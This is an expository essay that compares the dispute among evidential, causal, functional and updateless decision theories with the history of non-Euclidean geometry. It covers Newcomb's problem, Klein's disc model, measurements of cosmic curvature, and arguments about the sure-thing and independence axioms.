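# Whether the right decision theory depends on the environment: the comparison with non-Euclidean geometry

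## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should pick the option with the highest expected value. Since the late 1960s, though, they have disagreed about how to calculate that value when something in the agent's surroundings can predict the agent's choice or tends to make the same one. The disagreement has produced several rival theories, each with defenders who regard it as the correct account of rational choice.

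Geometry had a dispute that looks similar. For about two thousand years, mathematicians asked whether Euclid's parallel postulate, his assumption about lines that never meet, was true. They ended up with several consistent geometries, and which one describes actual space became a separate question for physics. Perhaps the question of which decision theory is correct will split in the same way, so that the answer depends on the agent's environment. The environment here is everything outside the agent that determines what its choices lead to, including anything that predicts or copies the agent.

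### Expected utility

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. Studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, though she may be tempted not to because both passing and failing are better for her without studying.

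One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. For a student deciding whether to study, not studying dominates studying if the states are "she passes" and "she fails", but it is the worse choice because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the options. They disagree about whether "independent" should mean that the act has no effect on the state or that the act is no evidence about it.

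### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, on which decision theories disagree. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published an article on it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in Box B, and if it forecast two-boxing, it left Box B empty. Nothing she does now can change the contents, and she knows all of this. The predictor has accuracy p, meaning that whichever choice she makes, the forecast matches it with probability p.

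| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(state | act) × U(act, state)

Here U is the utility of the outcome, measured in dollars for simplicity, and P(state | act) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state and the act together divided by the probability of the act. In effect, the agent picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had picked. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000. At p = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes Box B alone.

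Causal decision theory (CDT) weights states by probabilities that the act does not causally affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists several ways to make this exact. In the one due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent divides her uncertainty among hypotheses K, each a full account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does, and calculates

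EU(act) = Σ P(K) × U(act, K)

with the same P(K) for every act. Newcomb's problem needs only two such hypotheses, "Box B is full" and "Box B is empty". If q is her probability that Box B is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy can still influence q. An agent who expects to take both boxes, and who trusts a predictor with p = 0.99, should put q at about 0.01, which makes the two sums $10,000 and $11,000. The gap is the same, and an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

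The predictor's high accuracy only makes the problem more dramatic. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the agent estimates the predictor's reliability at more than 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

Schwarz gives an argument for two-boxing that I suspect has converted a good many people.

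Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into Box B and wants her to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether Box B is full or empty. Since she knows what the advice would be, she can follow it without having such a friend. Evidentialists reply that a one-boxer can be 99% sure of a million, and that one-boxers do tend to leave richer. The friend's advice is hard to resist if one accepts that the agent should ask what her act would change, but evidentialists don't accept this. Schwarz reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

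### A copy and a lesion

Newcomb's problem can also arise with a copy in place of the predictor. In this literature, a copy is another agent whose choice correlates with one's own because it decides in the same or a similar way. Lewis imagined two separated prisoners, each of whom may take $1,000 and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, yet both do better if both decline than if both take it. If the prisoners are alike enough, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, although neither can affect the other. A prisoner who follows EDT declines the thousand, and one who follows CDT takes it. Lewis sided with CDT no matter how alike the prisoners are, and he regarded the case as two Newcomb problems side by side. The case is also closer to ordinary life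 than the original problem, since people who think alike are more common than predictors who scan brains.

The smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980, is a problem for EDT instead. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which people with the lesion develop the cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT she smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion. Under EDT, on the usual reading, she refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining does not lower her chance of cancer.

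Defenders of EDT have a good answer, called the tickle defense. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, largely concede the point. They add that nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation that was supposed to worry the agent would not exist, and they recommend that philosophers drop the case. The case is therefore a weak refutation of EDT, but it remains a useful contrast with Newcomb's problem, because a lesion and a predictor can have the same statistical relation to a choice while differing in another way.

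Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion case in that a follower of CDT benefits from committing in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she should accept a contract that binds her to one-box, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. She should refuse a contract that binds her not to smoke, because signing doesn't change her chance of having the lesion.

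### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) around that difference. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world computing the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other, also working properly, shows the old one. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence but excludes merely statistical correlations.

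In Newcomb's problem the predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so when she imagines the procedure producing "one-box", she also imagines a forecast of one-boxing, with probability 0.99. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she one-boxes. For much the same reason, she declines the thousand when she faces a close enough copy of herself. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she holds her chance of cancer fixed while she compares the options, and she smokes. FDT's single rule therefore gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as CDT in the lesion case.

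The rule doesn't explain how to work out what would follow if the agent's procedure had a different output. A procedure with a given input has only one output, just as a sum has only one answer, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from something logically impossible. Proponents of CDT can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's developed account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nothing comparable exists for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. For now, theorists have to specify for themselves which parts of the world depend on the agent's procedure. This is easy for a stipulated predictor or an exact copy of the agent, but much harder for a person who is only somewhat like the agent.

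Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) pictured the agent as a program and each possible world as a larger program that runs it, possibly in several places. The agent receives an input representing all its memories and sensory data. It considers what would happen in each larger program if it returned each possible output, and it returns the output whose results it prefers. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not first update its probabilities on the input.

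In a later version the agent chooses a whole policy, a complete list of what to do on each input it might receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it carries out f. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before it looks at any input. When an input arrives, it does what the policy lists for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of FDT that ranges over policies, though they note that the choice of form makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

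### When both boxes are transparent

In each case so far, FDT and UDT agree with either EDT or CDT. In a variant of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, they disagree with both. Box B is transparent too, so the agent sees what it holds before she chooses. The predictor has put the million in Box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only Box B on seeing both boxes full. Suppose she sees that the million is there.

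Under both CDT and EDT, she takes both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. In the original problem, one-boxing was evidence that Box B contained the million, but now that she can see into Box B, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. Under both theories, she takes what she sees as given before comparing the options, which then differ only by the extra $1,000.

A follower of UDT compares policies instead. Let p be 0.99 again, and suppose that she will take both boxes whenever Box B is empty. If her policy is to leave Box A when Box B is full, she has a 99% chance of finding a full box and collecting $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that the predictor errs and she collects $1,000. Her expected total is $990,010. If her policy is to take both boxes even when Box B is full, she has a 1% chance of collecting $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of collecting $1,000, for an expected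 total of $11,000. So she adopts the first policy and leaves Box A even though she can see the $1,000 in it. FDT leads to the same act, because the agent uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing, but doesn't hold it fixed when she compares outputs.

Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since the agent is then certain to get $1,000 more than if she takes one. He accepts that, in this problem, nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and most of those who take both get $1,000. Both sides calculate correctly, but Schwarz assesses an act given what the agent knows when she performs it, while a defender of UDT assesses a policy without assuming that she sees a full box.

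### One title or several

EDT, CDT and FDT agree about many ordinary decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories give the same answer whenever the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes, as with the student and her exam. They can disagree when the act is also correlated with something it doesn't cause, and the standard examples involve predictors or copies of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that followers of CDT earn more than followers of EDT in some well-known problems and less in others, so a person could in principle outdo both by switching between the theories at the right moments. They took this as a reason to look for one theory that does better than either.

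Each decision theory might instead be right for its own kind of environment, much as each geometry is right for its own kind of space. But causal theorists do not limit CDT to worlds without predictors. They know about the predictor and the payoffs and still recommend taking both boxes. The payoffs alone therefore do not settle whether the theories are rivals or suit different environments.

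## How the dispute over parallel lines ended

Euclid wrote the *Elements* around 300 BCE, and until the nineteenth century almost everyone thought his system was the only possible geometry and the correct description of physical space. Mathematicians found that other geometries were possible by studying what follows from different axioms. A few decades later, physicists gave up the belief that Euclid's geometry correctly describes physical space, and astronomers are still measuring which geometry does.

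### The fifth postulate

Euclid started from definitions, some general principles about equality, and five postulates. Several postulates permit a construction, such as drawing a straight line between any two points or a circle with any centre and radius. The fifth, which is more complicated, is that if a straight line crosses two others, and the interior angles on one side of it add up to less than 180 degrees, then those two lines, extended far enough, meet on that side. Given Euclid's other assumptions, this is equivalent to the claim that exactly one line through any point off a given line is parallel to it, meaning that the two lie in the same plane and never meet.

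Many readers thought the parallel postulate was a theorem that Euclid had failed to prove. It reads like a statement of fact. Euclid also proved its converse, that if two lines crossed by a third meet on one side, the interior angles on that side add up to less than 180 degrees. And he proved his first 28 propositions without using the postulate.

The postulate is not self-evident either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* explains. A hyperbola keeps getting closer to its asymptotes but never reaches them, so getting closer does not guarantee meeting. If two lines start one metre apart, one at a right angle to the segment between them and the other tilted towards the first by a millionth of a degree, the postulate implies that they meet about 57,000 kilometres away, which no drawing could confirm.

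Most attempted proofs failed because they assumed something equivalent to the postulate. In the seventeenth century, for instance, the English mathematician John Wallis derived it from the seemingly harmless assumption that every triangle has scale copies of any size. This assumption holds only if the postulate does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* reports that G. S. Klügel examined many attempts in his 1763 dissertation and found them all faulty.

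The Italian Girolamo Saccheri published the most instructive of the failed attempts in 1733. He took a base, raised two equal sides at right angles to it, and joined their tops. Without the fifth postulate, one can prove that the top angles are equal, but not that they are right angles. If they are right angles, the postulate follows. Saccheri therefore tried to show that obtuse and acute top angles each lead to a contradiction.

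Saccheri could rule out obtuse angles, because they conflict with Euclid's assumption that a line can extend indefinitely. With acute angles he deduced one odd theorem after another without reaching a contradiction. He finally declared one of his results "repugnant to the nature of the straight line" and considered the postulate proved. But his idea of the nature of a straight line came from Euclid, so he had assumed what he set out to prove. Many of the odd theorems were sound, and later geometers rediscovered them as theorems of a different geometry.

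### Bolyai and Lobachevsky

In the 1820s János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently assumed that more than one parallel to a line passes through a point off it. They kept Euclid's other assumptions and worked out what followed, instead of looking for a contradiction. Mathematicians now call the resulting system hyperbolic geometry. Bolyai also identified the theorems that hold whether or not the parallel postulate does, which he called absolute geometry. Carl Friedrich Gauss had been working on similar ideas since the 1790s but did not publish them because he feared a scandal.

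Let *a* be a line, Q a point off it, and P the point on *a* closest to Q. In Euclid's geometry, the only line through Q that misses *a* is the one at 90 degrees to PQ. In hyperbolic geometry, a line through Q misses *a* whenever its angle with PQ is at least μ, an angle smaller than 90 degrees, and meets *a* otherwise. The angle μ is close to 90 degrees when PQ is short and shrinks as PQ gets longer, so someone confined to a small region would have trouble telling the two geometries apart.

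The angles of a hyperbolic triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area. The shortfall behaves like an area because it adds up in the same way. If a line from one corner to the opposite side cuts a triangle in two, the angles of the two pieces add up to the original angles plus 180 degrees where the cut meets the side. The angles of two Euclidean triangles would total 360 degrees, so the shortfalls of the pieces add up to the shortfall of the whole.

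Since a larger triangle has angles that add up to less, no triangle has a scale copy of a different size, which is why Wallis's assumption was not harmless. The shortfall cannot exceed 180 degrees, so a triangle's area has an upper limit. There are also no rectangles, because a four-sided figure with three right angles has an acute fourth angle.

None of this is obviously contradictory, but Saccheri had not found a contradiction either, and the next theorem might have revealed one. Lobachevsky partly answered this worry. His formulas for triangles have the same form as the standard ones for triangles on a sphere, and he argued that any contradiction in his geometry would therefore have a counterpart in Euclid's. Few mathematicians paid attention until the late 1860s, when a more convincing argument appeared.

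### A hyperbolic plane inside a circle

The more convincing argument uses a model, a set of familiar objects that satisfy the unfamiliar axioms. The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami published one in 1868, and the German mathematician Felix Klein developed it in 1871 using projective geometry. The model can be built using only a circle on an ordinary Euclidean plane.

The model uses only the interior of a circle of radius 1. A "point" is a point inside the circle, and a "line" is a chord without its two endpoints. Exactly one chord passes through any two interior points, so exactly one "line" joins any two "points", as in Euclidean geometry.

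Suppose the given line is the horizontal diameter, and let Q be the point halfway between the centre and the top of the circle. A straight line through Q with slope *m* crosses the horizontal axis at a distance of 0.5/|*m*| from the centre. The crossing is inside the circle only if *m* is greater than 0.5 or less than −0.5. Every chord through Q with a slope between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore misses the diameter, and there are infinitely many of them. The chords with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 run to the diameter's endpoints, which lie on the circle and so are not points of the model. These two chords correspond to the lines at angle μ in Lobachevsky's account.

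A natural objection is that many of these chords would meet the diameter if one extended them beyond the circle, and that a chord is a short segment whereas Euclid's lines go on forever. Klein's answer was to measure distance differently. If a chord has endpoints A and B, and P and R lie on it in the order A, P, R, B, then the distance between P and R in the model is

d(P, R) = ½ ln[(AR × PB) / (AP × RB)]

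where AR, PB and so on are ordinary lengths. Measured this way, a point 0.9 of the way from the centre to the edge is 1.47 units from the centre. A point 0.99 of the way out is at 2.65 units, and one 0.999 of the way out is at 3.80. Each further decimal place adds about 1.15 units, so the total has no limit. A traveller inside the model who took steps of constant length, by this measure, would never reach the edge. Every "line" is infinitely long, and there is nothing beyond the circle for it to extend into.

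Two figures count as congruent if some transformation carries one to the other while mapping the disc onto itself and chords onto chords. Angles also need a new measure, which generally differs from what a protractor would show on the page. With these definitions, the interior of the circle satisfies all of Euclid's assumptions except the fifth postulate.

If someone derived a contradiction from the hyperbolic axioms, we could replace "line" with "chord" throughout the derivation, "distance" with Klein's formula, and so on. Each axiom would become a statement about circles and chords that Euclidean geometers can prove, and each step of reasoning would remain valid, so the result would be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. Hyperbolic geometry is therefore consistent if Euclidean geometry is. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré compared this procedure to translating a German text with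 a dictionary. In *Poincaré on non-Euclidean geometry*, Poincaré (1902) used a different model, made of spheres and circles that cut a plane at right angles.

The model also explains why nobody had managed to prove the fifth postulate. If the postulate followed from the other assumptions, it would hold wherever they hold, including inside the circle, but it fails there. According to Poincaré, the French Academy of Sciences still received one or two new attempted proofs a year.

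This result is relative, because it assumes that Euclid's geometry is consistent. Conversely, a contradiction in Euclid's plane geometry would also be a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry, because Bolyai and Lobachevsky had found that three-dimensional hyperbolic space contains a surface on which Euclid's plane geometry holds. Anyone who rejects one of the two geometries as incoherent therefore has to reject the other as well.

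### True of what?

One could still say that chords aren't really lines. The logician Gottlob Frege made this kind of complaint to David Hilbert, whose *Foundations of Geometry* appeared in 1899. Hilbert asked readers to consider three collections of objects, which he called points, lines and planes, and a few relations between them. He did not say what any of these were, and only required them to satisfy his axioms. To show that one axiom did not follow from the rest, he found objects that satisfied all the axioms except that one. Frege objected that Hilbert could apply the axioms to such far-fetched objects only by changing the meanings of the words.

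Hilbert replied that this was unavoidable and not a defect. He said a theory is a framework of relations, and its basic elements can be anything that stands in those relations. If love, law and a chimney-sweep satisfied the axioms, Pythagoras's theorem would be true of them.

If Hilbert is right, the parallel postulate is true or false only of a particular structure. It is true of the lines of Euclid's plane and false of the chords in Klein's disc. Poincaré made the same point when he called the axioms "definitions in disguise". A geometer who affirms the postulate and one who denies it are describing different structures, and the theorems both have proved remain valid.

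This separates geometry into two subjects that had seemed to be one. Pure geometry is the study of what follows from a given set of axioms, and physical geometry is the study of which axioms describe actual space. The economist Ken Binmore has used this history in discussing decision theory. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, which is ultimately about ethics, Clarke-Doane calls the pure version of the parallel question misconceived but accepts that the physical version has an answer.

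### Geometries with no parallels

A geometry with no parallels requires changing more than the fifth postulate, because Euclid's other assumptions guarantee that every line has at least one parallel through any point not on it. If we draw a perpendicular from the point to the line, and then a new line through the point at right angles to that perpendicular, the new line is parallel to the original. Euclid could show that the two lines never meet using only his other assumptions.

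On a sphere, the shortest path between two points lies along a great circle, a circle such as the equator that divides the sphere in half, so great circles are the natural counterparts of straight lines. Any two meridians cross the equator at right angles, yet they meet at the poles. But infinitely many great circles pass through both poles, whereas Euclid allows only one line through two points. A great circle also closes on itself, so it has a finite length but no end.

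Klein found a version, elliptic geometry, in which two points determine a single line. One way to get it is to count each pair of opposite points on the sphere as one point. Its lines are still closed loops, and no point on a loop is between two others in Euclid's sense, so one also has to give up some of the usual assumptions about order. Obtuse angles therefore do contradict the rest of Euclid's system, and keeping them requires changing it. Saccheri's treatment of obtuse angles thus holds up much better than his treatment of acute ones.

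| | Hyperbolic | Euclidean | Spherical or elliptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallels through a point off a line | Infinitely many | One | None |
| Angles of a triangle | Less than 180° | 180° | More than 180° |
| Curvature | Negative | Zero | Positive |
| Changes to Euclid | Fifth postulate only | None | Fifth postulate and others |

### Measuring the curvature of space

The table uses Gauss's definition of curvature for surfaces. He proved that this curvature depends only on distances within the surface, so inhabitants who could never leave the surface could still measure it. A cylinder has zero curvature in this sense, because one can roll a flat sheet of paper into a cylinder without stretching it. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R² everywhere.

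For a triangle on a surface of constant curvature K, with angles in radians (π radians is 180 degrees),

(sum of the angles) − π = K × area

A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three 90-degree angles. They add up to 270 degrees, which is 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, more than in a flat triangle. The triangle covers an eighth of the globe, so its area is 4πR²/8, or πR²/2. Multiplying that area by the curvature, 1/R², gives π/2, the same as the excess in the angles.

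The formula also shows why small triangles are of little use. On the Earth's surface, a triangle with an area of one square kilometre has an excess of about 0.005 seconds of arc, far too small to measure with a protractor. Detecting a curvature of space therefore requires the largest triangles available. Lobachevsky tried triangles with stars at their corners, but his results were inconclusive. A clear shortfall or excess in the angle sum would rule out Euclidean geometry, but a sum of 180 degrees within the margin of error would leave open a curvature too small for the instruments to detect.

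In a lecture of 1854, Bernhard Riemann extended Gauss's curvature to spaces of any number of dimensions and allowed it to vary from point to point. He also suggested that the geometry of physical space might depend on the forces acting in it. Einstein based general relativity on Riemann's mathematics in 1915. In that theory, matter and energy curve spacetime, and light and freely falling bodies follow its straightest paths. The geometry of space therefore varies from place to place and is not exactly Euclidean near a massive body such as the Sun.

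The remaining question is how space curves on average over the largest distances. Cosmologists describe this curvature with a number, Ω_K, which has the opposite sign to the curvature. If Ω_K is positive, space has negative curvature and is "open", like hyperbolic space. If Ω_K is negative, space has positive curvature and is "closed", and if Ω_K is zero, space is flat.

Some of the best evidence about the curvature of space comes from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light that telescopes can detect. Its hot and cold patches have a characteristic size that physicists can calculate. An observer on Earth and the two edges of a patch form an enormous triangle. For a patch of a given size at a given distance, the angle at the observer is larger in a closed space than in a flat one, and smaller in an open one. Measurements by the BOOMERanG experiment were among the first strong evidence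 that space is close to flat, according to *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe* (2026).

The tightest of several bounds from 2026 comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and quasars. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (July 2026) combines those maps with data on the microwave background and gives Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This value is about two standard deviations from zero, on the open side, and the DESI team still considers it consistent with a flat universe. Even if 0.0021 were exactly right, the radius of curvature would be roughly 310 billion light-years, several times the distance to the edge of the observable universe.

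A newer bound, from October, uses distant quasars that appear as several images because galaxies in front of them bend their light. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) combines these observations with microwave background data from the Planck satellite and gives Ω_K as −0.003 ± 0.004. The Planck data alone favour a closed universe, with Ω_K around −0.043. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) combines measurements of how matter bends the microwave background with other data on that background and gives −0.0048 ± 0.0048.

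These results depend partly on assumptions about how the universe has expanded. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) reduces that dependence by leaving out the microwave background and comparing two kinds of evidence about distance. The expansion rate at different times determines how far away an object is along the line of sight. The apparent brightness of an exploding star depends on how much its light has spread out, and light spreads over a larger area in an open space than in a flat one. The mismatch between the two gives the curvature, whatever kind of dark energy drives the expansion.

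Turner and colleagues found values of Ω_K between 0.22 and 0.33, depending on the sample of exploding stars, each about two standard deviations from zero. This is much weaker evidence for an open universe than it looks. The three results are not independent, because they share the same DESI data. When the nearer stars were dropped, the preference for an open universe weakened in every sample and changed sign in one. The uncertainties are also around a hundred times as large as those of the DESI bound. Space on the largest scales is flat or very close to it, and the data do not yet show which way it curves, if it curves at all.

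### Rods, light rays and conventions

All these measurements rely on an assumption about which physical things are straight or keep their length. Poincaré asked what would happen if somebody measured a huge triangle of light rays and found that its angles added up to less than 180 degrees. One could say that light travels in straight lines and space is hyperbolic, or that space is Euclidean and the light rays curve. Poincaré thought no experiment could decide between these two descriptions.

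In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré imagined a world inside a large sphere, hottest at the centre and cooling to absolute zero at the boundary. Every object there shrinks in proportion to its temperature, whatever it is made of, and adjusts instantly. People walking outwards would shrink along with their rulers, and their steps would get shorter, so they would never reach the boundary. Their measurements would fit hyperbolic geometry, and they would think they lived in an infinite hyperbolic space. An outsider could describe the same world as a Euclidean ball in which rulers shrink as they move towards the boundary.

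Poincaré concluded that the question of whether Euclidean geometry is true "has no meaning", like the question of whether the metric system is true. This view is called conventionalism. He thought that experience with solid objects guides the choice of geometry and that some geometries are simpler to use than others, so the choice is not arbitrary. He predicted that Euclid's geometry would always be the most convenient.

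Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, worked out more exactly where the convention comes in. In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1958, translated from a 1928 book), he described a huge sheet of glass with a hemispherical hump in the middle. Light from above casts the shadow of every object on the glass onto a flat, opaque plane below. People live on both surfaces. On the lower one, a strange force stretches or shrinks everything to match the shadows. Both groups would get the same measurements and conclude that their surface had a hump.

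If the force were ordinary heat, the people on the lower surface could discover it, because copper rods expand more than wooden ones, so measuring with each would give different geometries. Reichenbach called such forces differential. He called a force universal if it affected every material equally and no wall could block it. Such a force would show up only in the geometry people measured. If universal forces are allowed, nobody can tell by measuring whether two rods in different places are really the same length.

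He argued that a coordinative definition was lacking, his term for a definition that ties the concept of equal length to some physical object or process. One such definition is that a rod keeps its length when moved, provided that no differential forces act on it. Adopting this definition is a choice, but once someone has made it, the geometry of space is a matter of fact.

On this account, observation tests a geometry only in combination with such a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* presents this position as opposed to both Poincaré's and that of Kant, who thought that the geometry of space could be known in advance of experience. When one compares the combination with observation, the right geometry turns out to be non-Euclidean. Gravity is the important case, because it affects all measuring instruments in the same way. Giovanelli's *'Geometrization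 of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'* explains that Reichenbach recommended treating the instruments as undistorted and letting them define a single geometry, in general a curved one.

Realists about geometry deny that the alternative descriptions are equally good. Anyone who wants to keep Euclidean geometry despite general relativity has to add a universal force that has no independent evidence and is exactly strong enough, everywhere, to make space look curved. One could protect almost any theory this way, and scientists don't normally take that as a reason to think there is no fact of the matter. The translation into Euclidean terms may not even be possible, because if space turned out to be closed like a sphere, one could not match it point for point with infinite Euclidean space without a tear somewhere.

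Bertrand Russell had objected earlier that, whatever distance turns out to be, we know before making any convention that London is more than a metre from Paris. Poincaré replied that we know this only through experience with solid objects. That is a fair account of how people learn about distances, but it does not follow that convention determines the distances themselves.

The realists seem to have the stronger argument about general relativity. Poincaré's own test was convenience, and physicists found it more convenient to give up Euclidean geometry than to keep it and add the extra forces. DiSalle writes in *Conventionalism and Modern Physics* that conventionalism has been in retreat for half a century in the face of arguments that the supposedly equivalent geometries are not equivalent. But he adds that Poincaré and Reichenbach knew such arguments and even proposed some of them. In his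 account, they were mainly trying to explain where geometrical postulates come from, and did not deny that one can choose rationally between geometries.

A fairly modest part of their view survives, which is that someone has to say what counts as a straight path before a measurement can bear on the parallel postulate. Cosmologists agree on what counts as one. The teams whose values of Ω_K lean in different directions all treat light as following the straightest paths in spacetime. Their results differ because of the data they combine and what they assume about the expansion of the universe.

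## The argument for treating decision theories like geometries

Several people have compared decision theory with the history of geometry, but they disagree about which assumption corresponds to the parallel postulate. The choice matters because it determines which alternative theories result. Dropping two of the candidates leads to new ways of valuing gambles, which is a separate subject from the dispute between EDT and CDT. Another candidate, the assumption that the states of the world are independent of what the agent does, is much more relevant to that dispute.

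### Binmore on small and large worlds

In 2017, Binmore compared Euclid's geometry to the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, and the parallel postulate to Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts have the same results if it rains. According to the principle, an agent's preference between them should depend only on their results if it stays dry.

Euclid's geometry works for fields and buildings but fails for triangles that cover much of the globe. Binmore thinks Savage's theory likewise works only in what Savage called a small world, where the agent can consider in advance every piece of information she might receive. She asks what she would believe after learning each one and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then only keeps track of conclusions she has already reached.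 Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world. In a large world, such as science or finance, an agent may meet an event she never considered, and she may then have good reason to rethink her beliefs instead of applying the rule.

Binmore also sketches an alternative in which an agent values a bet by a weighted average of a lower and an upper probability. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. The agent might give white a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. If she puts 60% of the weight on the lower figure, the average is about 0.27. Red has a probability of 1/3, so she would rather bet on red than on white, and for the same reason she prefers red to black. No ordinary probabilities fit both preferences, because black and white together have a probability of 2/3 and so can't both be less likely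 than red.

Binmore argues that the right method depends on the environment, specifically on how much of the world an agent can think through. His argument doesn't involve predictors or copies. He exempts game theory from his criticism because a game is a small world almost by definition. Newcomb's problem, with two acts and four payoffs, seems to be a small world too. If it is, EDT and CDT disagree about a case where Binmore doesn't object to the standard theory.

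### Kendiukhov on the independence axiom

Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, chooses a close relative of the sure-thing principle. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions will act as if she maximises expected utility. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, her preferences must not run in circles, and they must not jump when probabilities change slightly. The fourth condition is the independence axiom. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers

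pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C

In other words, mixing the same thing into both options should not change which one she prefers.

Many people violate this axiom in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. Offered $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the second. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

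The two popular choices are still consistent with the other three axioms. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a rule that values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first pair, the certain million is worth 1. The gamble offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second pair, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02. An agent who follows this rule satisfies the other three axioms and makes both popular choices, so independence does not follow from those axioms. Klein's disc showed in roughly the same way that the parallel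 postulate does not follow from the other axioms of geometry.

Kendiukhov thinks the best argument for keeping independence is a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond. In Kendiukhov's summary, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together entail independence. An agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out her plans. She is a consequentialist, in a sense unrelated to ethics, if her choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen.

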